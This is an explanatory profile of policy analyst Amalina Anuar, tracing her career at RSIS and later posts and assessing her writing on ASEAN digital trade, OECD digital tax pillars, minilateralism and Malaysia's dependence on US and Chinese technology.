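# Amalina Anuar: career and writing on the digital economy, trade and international cooperation

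## Her career, from staff pages and author notes

Amalina Anuar is a policy analyst who writes about the digital economy, trade and Malaysian politics. She is known mainly for the short commentaries on Southeast Asia's digital economy that she published from 2018 to 2020 at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. One of them covered the talks over a global tax on digital businesses. She has since left RSIS, and her recent articles are about Malaysia. In November 2026, her author page on Fulcrum, a Southeast Asian commentary site, listed her as a Visiting Fellow at ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore, and Senior Director at FMT Business, the research arm of a Malaysian media company.

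Searches for her also return Amalina Annuar, a research manager at the Malaysian think tank IDEAS, and Amalina Abdul Nasir, who studied terrorism at another RSIS centre and has a contributor page at the Middle East Institute.

### RSIS and its centre on multilateralism

RSIS is a think tank and graduate school of Nanyang Technological University. It offers degree programmes, runs courses for senior military and national security officers, and has five research centres. According to Think Asia, an online library of work from Asian research institutes, RSIS aims to help policymakers think strategically about security and stability in the Asia Pacific. Four of the centres study security: defence and strategy, national security, terrorism, and "non-traditional" threats such as disease. Amalina worked at the fifth, the Centre for Multilateralism Studies (CMS).

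Multilateralism means cooperation among many states under shared rules. In trade, the usual example is the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *To Ratify or Not to Ratify* (2019), a commentary on whether Malaysia should join a Pacific trade pact, Amalina wrote that deals between two countries, or among the countries of one region, have "always been labelled second best" to multilateral ones. CMS has research programmes on diplomacy and security, on economic cooperation, and on international political economy, the study of how politics and markets shape each other across borders. It also runs a training series on trade and negotiation, and has published a quarterly, *Multilateral Matters*. In July 2026, RSIS's *Centre Staff* listed ten people at the centre, including its manager.

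Two further terms come up throughout her work. The first is digital trade, which Burri, in *Global Trade Governance in the Digital Era*, defines as international trade that is ordered or delivered digitally, or both, following the International Monetary Fund and other organisations. This broad definition covers shoes ordered from a foreign web shop, even though they arrive by post, as well as software downloaded from abroad.

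Data governance is the body of rules on how companies and governments may collect, use, store and move data. Businesses want data to cross borders freely, while governments also want to protect privacy, intellectual property, trade secrets and national security, according to *Current Status of ASEAN Data Governance and Its Implications for the DEFA* (Watanabe, Ogura and Oikawa, 2025). Countries balance these aims differently, and those differences themselves make it harder to move data. Amalina described the same trade-off more briefly in *ASEAN's Digital Economy: Getting the House in Order* (2019), as one between free data flows and security and privacy. She wrote that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had several models to choose from, including the European Union's data protection law and a set of privacy rules from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, and that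 each put different values first.

### What an RSIS Commentary is

Most of her signed work at RSIS is in the RSIS Commentary series, which publishes short, signed arguments about current policy questions. *Indo-Pacific Economic Vision* (2018), her earliest commentary with a firm date, is typical. It is roughly a thousand words long and has no footnotes or reference list. It opens with a two-sentence synopsis, then reports that Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, had given details in July of an American economic plan for the region. The body covers what the plan means for ASEAN and recommends what governments should do next. A line about the author follows.

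Her colleagues wrote to the same pattern. When a large Asian trade agreement took effect on 1 January 2022, Su-Hyun Lee and Kaewkamol Pitakdumrongkit of CMS published a commentary on it within four weeks, with a synopsis, four benefits and a closing look ahead. Amalina's commentary of 6 September 2018 is catalogued as number 145 for that year, and her commentary of 18 March 2019 as number 46, so the series published about four commentaries a week in both periods.

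RSIS has separate series for working papers, monographs and policy reports, so its commentaries are good evidence of what Amalina thought when she wrote them but weaker evidence for the figures they contain. For instance, *ASEAN's Digital Economy: Development, Division, Disruption* (2019) gives an estimate of US$240 billion for the value of the region's digital economy by 2025 without naming the source. Seven months later she used the same figure and called it "oft-touted".

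### Her posts and their dates

Author notes are the best evidence for Amalina Anuar's career because each one comes with a publication date. A note shows which post she held when the piece was published, but not when she was appointed or when she left.

Amalina was a Research Analyst at CMS by 6 September 2018 and still had that title on 6 November 2020, when she published *Digital Taxes* (2020). She had the same title in all three of her dated commentaries of 2019. RSIS lists its research analysts with its senior analysts and associate research fellows, separately from its faculty.

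By May 2022 she was a Senior Analyst at the same centre, according to an entry in the RSIS media log, last updated on 17 May 2022, which notes that Al Jazeera English had quoted her. Her title therefore changed at some point in the eighteen months after the tax commentary. One signed work dates from that period, a January 2021 policy report on cooperation among small groups of states, but its catalogue record gives the authors' names without their posts.

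She left RSIS at some point between May 2022 and April 2024. In April 2024 her author page at East Asia Forum, an online policy journal based at the Australian National University, described her as "an independent analyst and research consultant" and her CMS post as a former one. The description mentions no employer or clients.

Her two posts of 2026 came later still. The news site Reccessary, which republished one of her articles on 26 December 2025, lists the same two posts on its author page, *Amalina Anuar*. The page does not establish that she held both by that December, because websites update author pages when a contributor changes jobs, and the new title then appears beside old articles. The notes printed under her RSIS commentaries are more reliable for dating her posts, since each belongs to a single publication.

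FMT Business is the "strategy, intelligence and research arm" of FMT Media, the company behind the Malaysian news site Free Malaysia Today. Before she took a post there, her known employer was a university.

ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, which studies Southeast Asia and publishes books and commentaries, is closer to what she did before. Its ASEAN Studies Centre works on some of the questions that Amalina took up at RSIS. The centre's lead researcher for economics has digital policy and development finance as her main interests, according to her ISEAS profile, *Ms Kristina Fong Siew Leng*. In the same year that Amalina asked at RSIS whether Malaysia would ratify the CPTPP, the Pacific trade pact, ISEAS published a commentary by Tham (2019), *Why is Malaysia Slow to Ratify the CPTPP?*

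Her education is not in the public record. Her author notes list her posts but not her degrees, and the CMS staff page, which lists degrees, covers only current staff.

### Where she has published, and who has quoted her

Amalina's signed work has appeared with three publishers: RSIS, East Asia Forum and ISEAS.

RSIS published most of her work up to 2021. Besides the commentaries already named, she wrote *ASEAN Smart Cities* (2020), on how cities in the region should handle fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks amid geopolitical tension. Her busiest year there was 2019. The university's catalogue adds two works to the three commentaries dated that year. *RSIS-WTO Parliamentarian Workshop* (2019) argues that the WTO cannot deliver digital development until its members bridge their divides over development and geopolitics. The other is *ASEAN Economic Outlook 2019*. Of the works in this group,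 she co-wrote only the January 2021 policy report, *Minilateralism for multilateralism in the post-COVID age*, with Nazia Hussain, who was on the CMS staff in July 2026.

The cataloguers filed the 2018 commentary under "Amalina Anuar" and the March 2019 one under "Anuar, Amalina", so it helps to search that catalogue for both forms of her name.

She wrote at least two articles for East Asia Forum, both about 5G. *ASEAN, 5G and the Great Tech Game* came out on 29 April 2020, the same day as her RSIS commentary on smart cities. *5G in Singapore* followed on 11 August, after Singapore's mobile operators had picked Ericsson and Nokia over the Chinese company Huawei to build their networks. East Asia Forum advertises its contents as "peer reviewed analysis", but RSIS lists both pieces as op-eds, which is the more useful label for a reader weighing them as evidence.

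The third publisher is ISEAS, through its commentary site, Fulcrum. In November 2026, Fulcrum credited her with eight articles. The five at the top of her page all concern Malaysia, with topics including a new political party and the country's renewed interest in nuclear power. One of the five, on Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China, is labelled a "Long Read".

Other sites have republished some of these pieces. Reccessary carries the nuclear power article. Sites commonly republish Fulcrum articles, and Eco-Business, for example, reran a 2023 article by Elyssa Kaur Ludher, another ISEAS visiting fellow. Anuar's RSIS work was also republished. RSIS logged online copies of the 2018 and March 2019 commentaries the day after each first appeared. It logged *5G in Singapore* again on 12 August 2020, one day after East Asia Forum ran it. RSIS did not name the site in any of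 these three entries.

RSIS files such copies under "Media Mentions", the heading it also uses for journalists' interviews with its staff, so counting the entries would overstate how often the press sought her out. Only two known entries quote her. One is the 2022 Al Jazeera English article, and the other is *Can China Outsmart the United States* (2019), from an outlet not named in the log. The 2019 article concerned competition between China and the United States over smart city projects. In it, Amalina said it was "unclear" how Washington had meant to distribute a pledge of US$10 million or how the money had been used.

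## Her commentaries on the digital economy and digital taxes

In *ASEAN's Digital Economy: Development, Division, Disruption*, which RSIS published on 18 March 2019, Amalina wrote that the technological rivalry between the United States and China would bring Southeast Asia money and equipment, but could also split the region's digital market and disrupt the supply chains that run through it.

### Development, division, disruption

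Under "development" she wrote mainly about infrastructure. The region needed better networks and logistics, and rival powers were offering to help pay for them. China's offers came under the Digital Silk Road, part of its overseas infrastructure programme. Its fibre-optic cables had already raised data speeds, and the Chinese company Alibaba had a Digital Free Trade Zone in Malaysia, a logistics centre for cross-border online sales. The United States had put up US$25 million to attract private investment in digital networks and cybersecurity. Amalina thought Washington's commitment had lagged and that its partners were filling the gap, including Japan, which was to train 80,000 high-tech specialists. She also thought Alibaba's trading schemes for small and medium-sized firms might raise those firms' share of the region's exports, which was then 10 to 30 per cent.

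"Division" was mostly about 5G. Washington was pressing governments to ban Huawei's equipment, and ASEAN members had responded differently. The Philippines had approved 5G networks serviced by Huawei, while Thailand and Malaysia had approved trials. Amalina argued that fewer suppliers would mean more expensive equipment and less innovation, but she worried more about delay. Countries that still relied heavily on 3G could skip a generation, although she warned that 5G would not change much until uses such as smart factories became common. If Chinese and non-Chinese networks did not work together smoothly, traffic between them would cost more. Differing data rules could also raise costs, since a business might have to run its operations one way under liberal rules and another under protectionist ones.

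Amalina used "disruption" to refer to politics rather than automation. Governments were starting to treat technology in supply chains as a security risk, and companies might move production to avoid the new restrictions. Southeast Asia could gain some of that production, but the general uncertainty could still slow its growth. She did not mention AI or automation by name in the commentary. Her closest reference to either was a remark that companies could mine the region's data to develop "future technologies".

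She advised ASEAN not to pick a side. She wrote that excluding Chinese technology was "not viable" because the region's economies depended on one another and giving up neutrality would have repercussions. She proposed regional security standards for 5G suppliers and a framework for checking that foreign infrastructure projects served ASEAN's own plans. She also wanted governments to monitor how those projects affected small firms.

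The security standards are the most concrete of these ideas, but they would satisfy Washington only if its objection to Huawei was really about security. Amalina came close to conceding this in October 2019, when she wrote in *Getting the House in Order*, also for RSIS, that better cybersecurity was unlikely to fully reassure ASEAN's partners, especially if their concerns were "a front in a broader strategic competition".

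### Why a digital company can escape tax

Her RSIS commentary of 6 November 2020, *Digital Taxes: Multilateral Breakthrough or Falling Through?*, is easier to test because the negotiation it discusses has since advanced considerably.

Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. This rule worked reasonably well when companies needed premises to do much business abroad. But a company that streams films or sells online advertising can earn large sums in a country without premises there, and so owe no tax there on its profits.

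Governments were negotiating two remedies in the Inclusive Framework, a forum led by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Pillar One would let countries tax large companies that sell there without a physical base. Pillar Two would set a minimum tax on multinational companies. When Amalina wrote, the talks covered companies with revenue of at least €750 million, a threshold she called tentative. Negotiators had by then moved their deadline from December 2020 to mid-2021.

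She thought a deal mattered partly because governments were losing an estimated US$200 billion a year to tax havens, a figure she gave without naming its source. The estimate does not measure the tax that countries lose because streaming or advertising companies have no office there, though readers of a commentary on digital taxes could easily think it does. Companies of all kinds use tax havens, and the remedy for that is mainly Pillar Two.

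Governments also had few other ways to raise money from digital trade, because WTO members had agreed not to charge tariffs on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. This agreement, known as the e-commerce moratorium, has always been temporary, and in 2024 ministers extended it only until March 2026 at the latest. Amalina's point holds for part of Southeast Asia even without the moratorium, because Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam belong to the CPTPP, which has its own ban on such tariffs.

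Her other reason was the risk of a trade conflict. Without a common rule, more countries would introduce their own taxes on the revenue of digital businesses, known as digital services taxes. Other governments might see these taxes as discriminatory and retaliate against exports from the countries that levy them.

### What the governments disagreed about

The first versions of Pillar One applied to digital giants, which in practice meant American companies and a handful of Chinese and European ones. Washington called this discriminatory. Amalina disagreed, writing that the plan affected these companies because they gained most from the existing system, not because of their nationality. Negotiators had since added businesses that sell to consumers, which left it unclear which companies would be covered.

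The United States also wanted Pillar One to be optional, and its "Safe Harbour" proposal of December 2019 would have let companies choose whether to opt in. The weakness of this proposal is that companies that would pay more under the new rules have little reason to choose them, unless they fear that a patchwork of national taxes would cost them even more. Amalina reported that businesses were willing to comply with one global framework if it spared them such a patchwork.

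Pillar Two, the minimum tax, had more support. The United States and developing countries had generally supported introducing it first, and an OECD assessment suggested it might raise more revenue. Many governments still wanted the two pillars to advance together, because a minimum tax gives a country no new right to tax the companies that sell there.

Amalina wrote while the American election was still undecided, and she doubted that a change of president would settle the dispute over digital taxes. The Trump administration had left the talks in June, but she noted that both parties opposed such taxes on American companies and that the quarrel with US allies went back to the Obama years.

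Her most original point was that a government may need information held by another country to tax a multinational, and the other country can refuse to share it if it thinks the data would be insecure or the requesting country's privacy and civil liberties laws are too weak. Poorer countries are more likely to be refused on these grounds, and they need the revenue most. Amalina gave no figures for how often such refusals happen, so the effect is plausible but unmeasured. Still, a debate about tax rates would miss the problem that a country can win the right to tax a company and be unable to work out what the company owes.

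She proposed that governments stop treating digital taxes as a separate subject and include them in a broader agreement, where they could trade "compromises on this front" for concessions on digital trade. She did not specify what each side would concede. One possible bargain is that the United States would accept foreign taxes on its technology companies, and other governments would let those companies move data more freely. She added that governments would first have to stop treating so much of the subject as a matter of national security.

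Digital trade, however, was no easier to settle than digital tax. In RSIS's *Digital Development and Geopolitical Divides* (2019), Amalina described how far apart the main parties were at the WTO. The European Union and the United States wanted data to cross borders freely, and wanted to stop governments from requiring companies to store data locally or hand over source code. China favoured local storage on security grounds and preferred to discuss e-commerce in physical goods. Linking two stalled negotiations can allow the parties to trade concessions between them, but it can also mean that a deadlock in either one holds up the other.

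### An invented example

In this invented example, a streaming company has worldwide revenue of €30 billion and profit of €6 billion. It earns €600 million of that revenue, or 2 per cent, from subscribers in a country where it has no office. The example uses the tax rules that governments agreed in October 2021, because they had not fixed the rates when Amalina wrote.

Under the old rule, the country collects no tax on the company's profit. It can still charge a consumption tax on the subscriptions, much as it would on a cinema ticket.

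Pillar One applies to companies with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 per cent. This company's profit above that margin is €3 billion. A quarter of it, €750 million, goes into a pool that countries share according to where the sales took place. The country's 2 per cent share is €15 million of taxable profit, which brings in €3 million in tax at a corporate rate of 20 per cent.

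Pillar Two sets the minimum rate at 15 per cent. If the company books €1 billion of its profit in a tax haven that charges 5 per cent, it owes another €100 million, ignoring a deduction for staff and equipment. Either the haven or the company's home country can collect that money. The country with the subscribers gets nothing, because the company has no staff or property there.

A digital services tax of 3 per cent on the €600 million of local revenue would raise €18 million, six times as much as Pillar One would. The company would also owe the tax in years when it made a loss. This helps explain why some governments preferred their own taxes to a global deal, and why American companies disliked those taxes so much.

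Coverage also depends on a company's size. A company with revenue of €5 billion would exceed the €750 million minimum that Amalina described, but Pillar One as agreed in 2021 would not apply to it.

### What happened to the two pillars

At first, the talks went better than her commentary had suggested they might. In October 2021, more than 130 members of the Inclusive Framework, including the United States under President Biden, agreed to both pillars. They also agreed that countries would withdraw their digital services taxes once Pillar One took effect.

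Pillar One has not taken effect. The OECD published the text of a treaty in October 2023, and governments then missed their June 2024 target for signing it. The treaty needed ratification by at least 30 countries that were together home to at least 60 per cent of the companies it covered. They could not reach that percentage without the United States, where ratification would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Amalina had written that an agreement without the United States would be "defanged", but under these rules Pillar One could not take effect at all without it.

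Pillar Two went ahead first, as she had thought possible. Vietnam began to apply the minimum tax in 2024, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand followed in 2025. She had also rightly warned that governments' use of tax incentives to attract investment made the revenue from any deal hard to predict. The minimum tax took away much of the value of tax holidays, so Singapore has introduced refundable tax credits and Vietnam has set up a fund to support large investors. Some of the new revenue can therefore go back to companies in another form.

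She was too optimistic about American support for Pillar Two. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. That June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American multinationals from Pillar Two's main rules, and the Inclusive Framework adopted the exemption in January 2026. Other countries can still apply their own minimum taxes to profits that American companies book within their borders.

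The retaliation she feared has also happened, or at least been threatened. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In an October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Cambodia gave up such taxes in a similar agreement.

Governments did end up bargaining over digital taxes and trade together, as Amalina had proposed, but between two countries at a time and under the threat of tariffs. She had envisaged a concession on tax in return for one on digital trade. Malaysia instead made concessions on both in return for better treatment of its exports. Her article on the Malaysian agreement, Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector*, covers the terms on digital agreements and export controls but not digital services taxes, and she does not say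 there whether she still favours a combined bargain.

### Her views on data and algorithms

In her other commentaries on the digital economy, Amalina returns to the question of who gains from data. In 2018, when the United States was promoting "market-driven" digital rules in the region, she wrote for RSIS that governments should give local businesses room to grow and not expose young industries to global competition too early. As a warning, she pointed to some ASEAN countries that set out to build knowledge economies in the late 1990s but ended up supplying low-value back-office services. She also wanted new digital rules to be interoperable, meaning that countries could keep different rules as long as the rules worked together.

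Amalina made this case most fully in her 2019 commentary on the WTO talks. Only 76 of the WTO's 164 members were taking part. India had stayed out, and some developing countries feared that binding rules on free data flows would expose their companies to much larger foreign ones. Amalina took this fear seriously. She wrote that Viettel, a Vietnamese company that was developing 5G networks, would not have got started without finance controlled by the military, so strict new limits on state support could stop others from doing the same. But she thought staying out of the talks was a mistake. She preferred rules that would leave governments free to pursue security, privacy and development, as long as they did not use those aims as a cover for protectionism. It is hard to distinguish genuine uses of those aims from protectionist ones, and she left that to the negotiators.

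Writing about small firms in October 2019, she argued that ASEAN should drop local data storage rules for those that trade only small shipments, because the rules were a burden and did not achieve any public aim.

In RSIS's *Global Digital Economy* (2022), she wrote about a "data divide", arguing that data is worth most to those who can collect and process it in bulk. Developing countries mostly supply data or host the centres that store it, while companies from rich countries do the more profitable work. She thought a WTO agreement could help by giving countries without data laws a model to follow, and by offering them training in exchange for access to their markets. She suggested that the United States and China make a deal easier to reach by limiting the concessions they make to each other, and by no longer invoking the broad national security exemptions that held it up for everyone else.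 She also proposed easier terms for poorer countries, as in the WTO's 2013 agreement on customs procedures.

Her most detailed argument about data protection came in *Democracy and Digital Governance* (2021), which she wrote for RSIS after the Biden administration had presented democracy as the answer to digital authoritarianism. Amalina replied that democracies had not solved the problem either. Their laws rest on consent, where a company explains what it will collect and the user agrees. She doubted that ordinary people could keep track of all the data they gave away, or understand the legal language and the algorithms. Consent would get even harder as more devices came without a screen to show a notice.

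She also argued that the law protects individuals while much of the harm falls on groups. Her example was predictive policing, in which police analyse data to identify potential crime. If the system discriminates against a racial group, one member may struggle to win redress for the whole group, because that person must show that every member suffered actual injury. She did not say which country's law she meant, and the rules on group claims differ considerably between countries.

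She proposed a new international body for data governance, open to both democracies and non-democracies. She pointed out that China's draft privacy law of 2020 had borrowed from the European Union's, so the two sides had something to discuss. The body would need the backing of the United States and China, but she thought smaller countries with strong digital records, such as Estonia and Singapore, might lead it better. She expected it to share good practice and keep governments talking, but did not claim that it would align their rules.

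She also did not expect much from breaking up large technology companies. In RSIS's *Digital Destinies* (2021), she wrote that antitrust action leaves in place the business models that concentrate wealth and spread division. She criticised Facebook for blocking governments and researchers who wanted to examine its algorithms to tackle disinformation. She was still a Research Analyst in April 2021 but was a Senior Analyst by the time *Digital Destinies* came out on 4 October.

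No signed piece by Amalina on AI governance is known. Her remarks on algorithms and predictive policing come closest, and in 2026 she wrote about the trade in AI chips. Malaysia's export controls on these chips, introduced in July 2025, did not name any country. In her Fulcrum article, she argued that Malaysia gave up that caution in its trade agreement with the United States, which required it to mirror American export controls.

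In the same article, Amalina returns to the regional data rules she called for in 2019, when she urged ASEAN to speed up work on a "flexible, interoperable" framework. ASEAN has since negotiated a Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a common set of rules for digital trade among its members, and its ministers announced in October 2025 that they had settled most of the text. Amalina now sees the American agreement as a threat to DEFA. She wrote that Malaysia cannot honour both that agreement and its commitments under DEFA and the CPTPP, and pointed to a clause against digital arrangements that "jeopardise US interests". She did not identify a DEFA rule that the clause would conflict with. The risk is still real, because a government that must consider American interests before it signs a digital agreement has less freedom to agree common rules with its neighbours.

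## Her writing on cooperation between states and on Malaysia

In their RSIS policy report of January 2021, *Minilateralism for multilateralism in the post-COVID age*, Amalina and Nazia Hussain, a colleague at CMS, examined minilateralism, in which a few states with a common purpose work together without waiting for the rest. It has been proposed as a way to avoid delays in global negotiations, which have to satisfy many governments at once and can be held up by a quarrel between two large ones.

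Amalina and Hussain wrote that a small group can choose its members, concentrate on one issue and work informally, whereas global bodies had taken on more members with more diverse interests, and the rivalry between the United States and China had made their work more political. They were interested in small groups as a way to strengthen multilateral governance, and called using them as an alternative to it the more provocative idea. They wrote that small groups had a mixed record because of outside pressures and problems within the groups.

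Amalina and Hussain had earlier written about the Quad, a group made up of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, in RSIS's *BRI and Indo-Pacific* (2020). Early in the pandemic, the Quad held weekly meetings with New Zealand, South Korea and Vietnam about vaccines, trade and stranded citizens. Amalina and Hussain thought it significant that New Zealand and South Korea took part, because both had been wary that joining in could look like taking sides against China. But the pair also described the Quad as poorly coordinated, partly because the United States was unreliable, and divided over how to respond to China.

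Most of that commentary compares China's Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, with the American-backed "Free and Open Indo-Pacific". Amalina and Hussain thought that both had trouble winning trust. They thought China could make its ports and railways more acceptable by bringing in other countries and being more open about the terms. This would work less well for its digital and health projects, because critics associated the technology with authoritarian government. The American strategy put off countries that wanted vaccines or roads but did not want to join a campaign to contain China. They advised China to tone down its aggressive diplomacy and disinformation, and the United States to offer projects that would be worth having even if China had no rival programme.

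Small groups did become more prominent after the 2021 report, though mostly in security. The Quad held its first leaders' summit that March, and in September Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a defence pact. Neither does much to repair the WTO. The CPTPP is a better example of a small group leading to wider cooperation, because it grew out of a 2005 agreement among Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. But countries that join such a pact late must accept many rules that the first members wrote.

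Hussain later wrote on the subject without Amalina, in a contribution to 9DASHLINE's *In Forum* on the outlook for 2024. Its heading describes minilateralism as a complementary "or even an alternative" approach for the region. Amalina's later writing still favours multilateral bodies.

### Why trade totals can hide dependence

Her most detailed essay on Malaysia is *Neutrality by Sector*, which Fulcrum adapted from an ISEAS paper of 19 May 2026. Malaysia tries to stay neutral between the United States and China, partly because neutrality keeps both markets open to its companies. It succeeds by the usual measures. Both powers are major trading partners and investors, and the government took care to give President Trump's and President Xi's visits comparable ceremony.

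Amalina thinks these measures miss how hard some trading partners are to replace. Trade totals count a ringgit of furniture the same as a ringgit of computer chips, although a country can find another customer for furniture much more easily than another supplier of chip design software. She calls the problem "structural alignment", which occurs when an industry relies so heavily on another country's technology, materials, processing or standards that leaving would be very expensive. The dominant country can use that expense as leverage. If the industry is important enough, the dependent country's government will make concessions on other subjects to protect it, so dependence in one sector limits the neutrality of the whole country.

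This also makes her sceptical of trade agreements as a remedy. Under Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia has signed deals with the United Arab Emirates and four small European economies, revived talks with the European Union, and become a partner of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and India. She thinks such agreements help only if they give Malaysian industry another source of equipment, standards or processing. If factories sell to more countries but still use the same American tools, the dependence remains. The European Union, India and China could eventually offer alternatives in chips, but she considers none of them mature yet, and meanwhile Malaysia's ties to the American-led supply chain are deepening.

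### Chips

Malaysia's main role in the chip industry is to assemble, package and test chips. Amalina puts the country's share of the world's outsourced assembly and testing at 13 per cent. American rules apply to many of the things that Malaysian plants need, because American companies dominate chip design and design software, and American allies supply much of the equipment and materials. This makes the industry less balanced between the United States and China than the Chinese presence in it suggests. More than 80 Chinese firms work in Penang's electronics cluster, up from 16 before the United States tightened its export controls, and Chinese investors own 40 per cent of SilTerra, a Malaysian chipmaker.

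She sees two developments that could upset the balance. American-aligned firms in Malaysia work on advanced chips, including those for AI, while Chinese firms mostly work on older types for cars, medical devices and industrial machines. The two groups could operate side by side as long as American controls applied mainly to advanced chips. Washington is considering restrictions on older chips from China, which has 38 per cent of the packaging and testing market for them. If Washington imposes them, Malaysia's promise to mirror American export controls could affect Chinese firms already in Penang.

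The other development is Malaysia's own plan for better-paid work. The government wants to move into chip design and advanced packaging, which combines several small chips into a more powerful one and is critical for AI. This work depends even more on American technology. Amalina argues that Washington's need for Malaysia would not protect it, because "being needed means being subject to conditions, not exempt from them". But her discussion of rare earths suggests that being needed can protect a country, since China has leverage there because other countries need its supply. That leverage depends on how hard a country is to replace, and Malaysia, with 13 per cent of the market, is much easier to replace than China is in rare earths.

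### Rare earths and nuclear fuel

Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets of electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. Amalina regards Malaysia's rare earth sector as neutral for now, because it has one supply chain linked to the West and another to China. Lynas, an Australian company with American and Japanese backing, refines Australian ore at Kuantan. MCRE, a Malaysian company, extracts rare earths from local clay with technology from the Chinese state company Chinalco, and sends the ore to China.

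She expects Malaysia's rare earths sector to lean towards China as it grows. Miners extract the metals from Malaysia's clay deposits by dissolving them underground, a technique called in situ leaching that Chinese companies improved over decades. China also does 91 per cent of the world's separation and refining. Amalina points to Serra Verde, a Brazilian mine with similar clay and Western investors, which had to commit its ore to Chinese buyers because no one else could separate it. Lynas has the largest plant outside China for heavy rare earths, the scarcer group, but she puts its output at only 1,500 tonnes a year, against tens of thousands in China.

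Two of her figures call for caution. She cites a government plan that values Malaysia's 16 to 18 million tonnes of reserves at RM747 billion, but ISEAS's *Ambition Without Alignment* (2026) warns that the official estimate, which it gives as 16.1 million tonnes, still needs independent verification. She also writes that 99 per cent of rare earths in this type of clay are in China. If Malaysia's figure is even roughly right, that cannot be true of deposits, because China would need to have about 1.6 billion tonnes, many times the world's known reserves. Her argument doesn't depend on either number, since it rests on who has the technique and the refineries. But if the deposits turn out to be small, Malaysia will have less reason to make concessions to China in order to mine them.

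Nuclear power could leave Malaysia dependent on the United States as well as on Russia and China. In Fulcrum's *Critical Mass*, from December 2025, Amalina notes that the United States holds most of the intellectual property in nuclear technology, while Russia has 44 per cent of the world's capacity to enrich uranium. Russia and China also have the only small modular reactors in commercial operation, and they offer cheaper plants with subsidised loans. Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States bars it from buying reactors or fuel from "certain countries", widely understood to mean Russia and China. The ban does not apply when no other supplier offers comparable terms, which could be a large exception.

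Malaysia wants nuclear power partly for its data centres, and Amalina warns that reactors and data centres would both need a lot of water. Johor, a state with many of the data centres, has already told companies to delay expansion by 18 months because of water shortages. Her warning about reactors applies mainly to inland plants, because those on the coast usually use seawater for cooling. Five of the seven sites an earlier government considered were near the coast.

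### Does dependence amount to alignment?

It does by her definition, if leaving would cost enough. Amalina means that dependence narrows a government's options "before political choices are made", not that Malaysia has decided to support Washington. It is harder to show that dependence changes what governments do. Her main evidence is the trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025.

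Malaysia exported RM120 billion of electrical and electronic goods to the United States in 2024, about a fifth of the sector's exports, and half of that was chips. The chip industry supports 72,000 skilled workers and 7,200 local suppliers. President Trump had exempted chips from his main tariffs of 2025 but could still impose a 100 per cent tariff on them on national security grounds. In the agreement, Washington promised to consider Malaysia's cooperation when deciding on that tariff. Amalina writes that Beijing noticed Malaysia's tilt towards Washington and sought a new memorandum of its own two months later.

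This is good evidence that Malaysia gave up some neutrality to protect one industry, but weaker evidence that it did so because it depends on American technology. Washington was threatening a tariff, which gave it leverage because Malaysia sells many chips to American customers, as ordinary export figures show. Dependence on American design software would have mattered more if Washington had threatened to withhold it. Cambodia, whose exports to the United States are mostly clothes, shoes and bags, signed a similar agreement, so the fear of losing sales may have been enough.

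Nobody appears to have published a reply to her essay, but two other papers from 2026 approach the problem differently. RSIS's *Beyond the Alignment Scorecard*, published a few weeks before hers, argues that people misread Malaysia's relations with the United States when they see only great-power competition. It describes a deep partnership constrained by domestic politics, especially over the Middle East. Malaysia has openly criticised American policy there while its chip industry depended on American technology. Dependence therefore seems to restrict some policies, such as export controls, much more than others.

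ISEAS's *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0* (2026) describes Malaysian neutrality as a kind of insurance and identifies the trade agreement as the main danger to it. It warns of "poison pill provisions" that might let Washington end that neutrality unilaterally. If the agreement is the problem, Malaysia could try to renegotiate it, but if Amalina is right, Malaysia would still need American technology afterwards.

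She recommends that Malaysia review its dependence sector by sector. This seems worth doing whether the danger is lost sales or lost technology, because national totals would hide both. She also wants multilateral bodies, such as those that set technology standards, to govern the bottlenecks so that no single country controls them. This is much harder, because the countries that control a bottleneck have little reason to give up their advantage. Standards bodies can help equipment from different suppliers work together, but they cannot make a government sell it.

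### Shorter essays on Malaysia

In her shorter Fulcrum essays, Amalina often argues that a proposed solution will achieve less than its supporters hope. In *Critical Mass*, she writes that nuclear power requires difficult bargains with state governments, which control land and may not want reactors or their waste. In *More Than a Legal Battle*, she argues that a court ruling will not settle the politics of the dispute between Petronas, the national oil company, and Sarawak, a state on Borneo, over the state's oil and gas. In *The Limits of Malaysia’s Anti-Corruption Efforts*, she claims that money recovered from corruption is too irregular to replace tax reform. *Parti Wawasan Negara’s Gambit* is about a new party that wants to be a "bridge" between two larger Malay-based parties, the Islamist PAS and its old rival UMNO. She thinks it is unlikely to succeed, because the two already talk to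 each other and UMNO does not yet want a formal partnership.

She has written about the Sarawak dispute more often than any other Malaysian subject. In *Petronas-Petros Dispute*, published by Fulcrum in 2024, she advised against a court fight between Petronas and Petros, Sarawak's own oil and gas company. She wrote that Petronas had a reasonable case, partly because Sarawak had not challenged the federal petroleum law of 1974 for decades. But Sarawak could make a Petronas victory worthless, for example by refusing work permits to the company's staff from the peninsula. She proposed that the federal government share some of its consumption tax revenue with the states, which would give them a steadier income than oil and gas.

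In April 2025, Fulcrum published Amalina's *The Geopolitical Risks of Malaysia’s Oil and Gas Fracas*, on Sarawak's claim to the seabed up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. She argued that the rights to this seabed belong to Malaysia, because only sovereign states can join the United Nations convention on the law of the sea. Malaysia could delegate the rights to Sarawak, but Sarawak's government would have weaker standing in a dispute with another country, and China already contests the Luconia Shoals off Sarawak's coast. She also wrote a longer survey of the possible outcomes, *Oil and gas contestations in Sarawak and Sabah* (2025).

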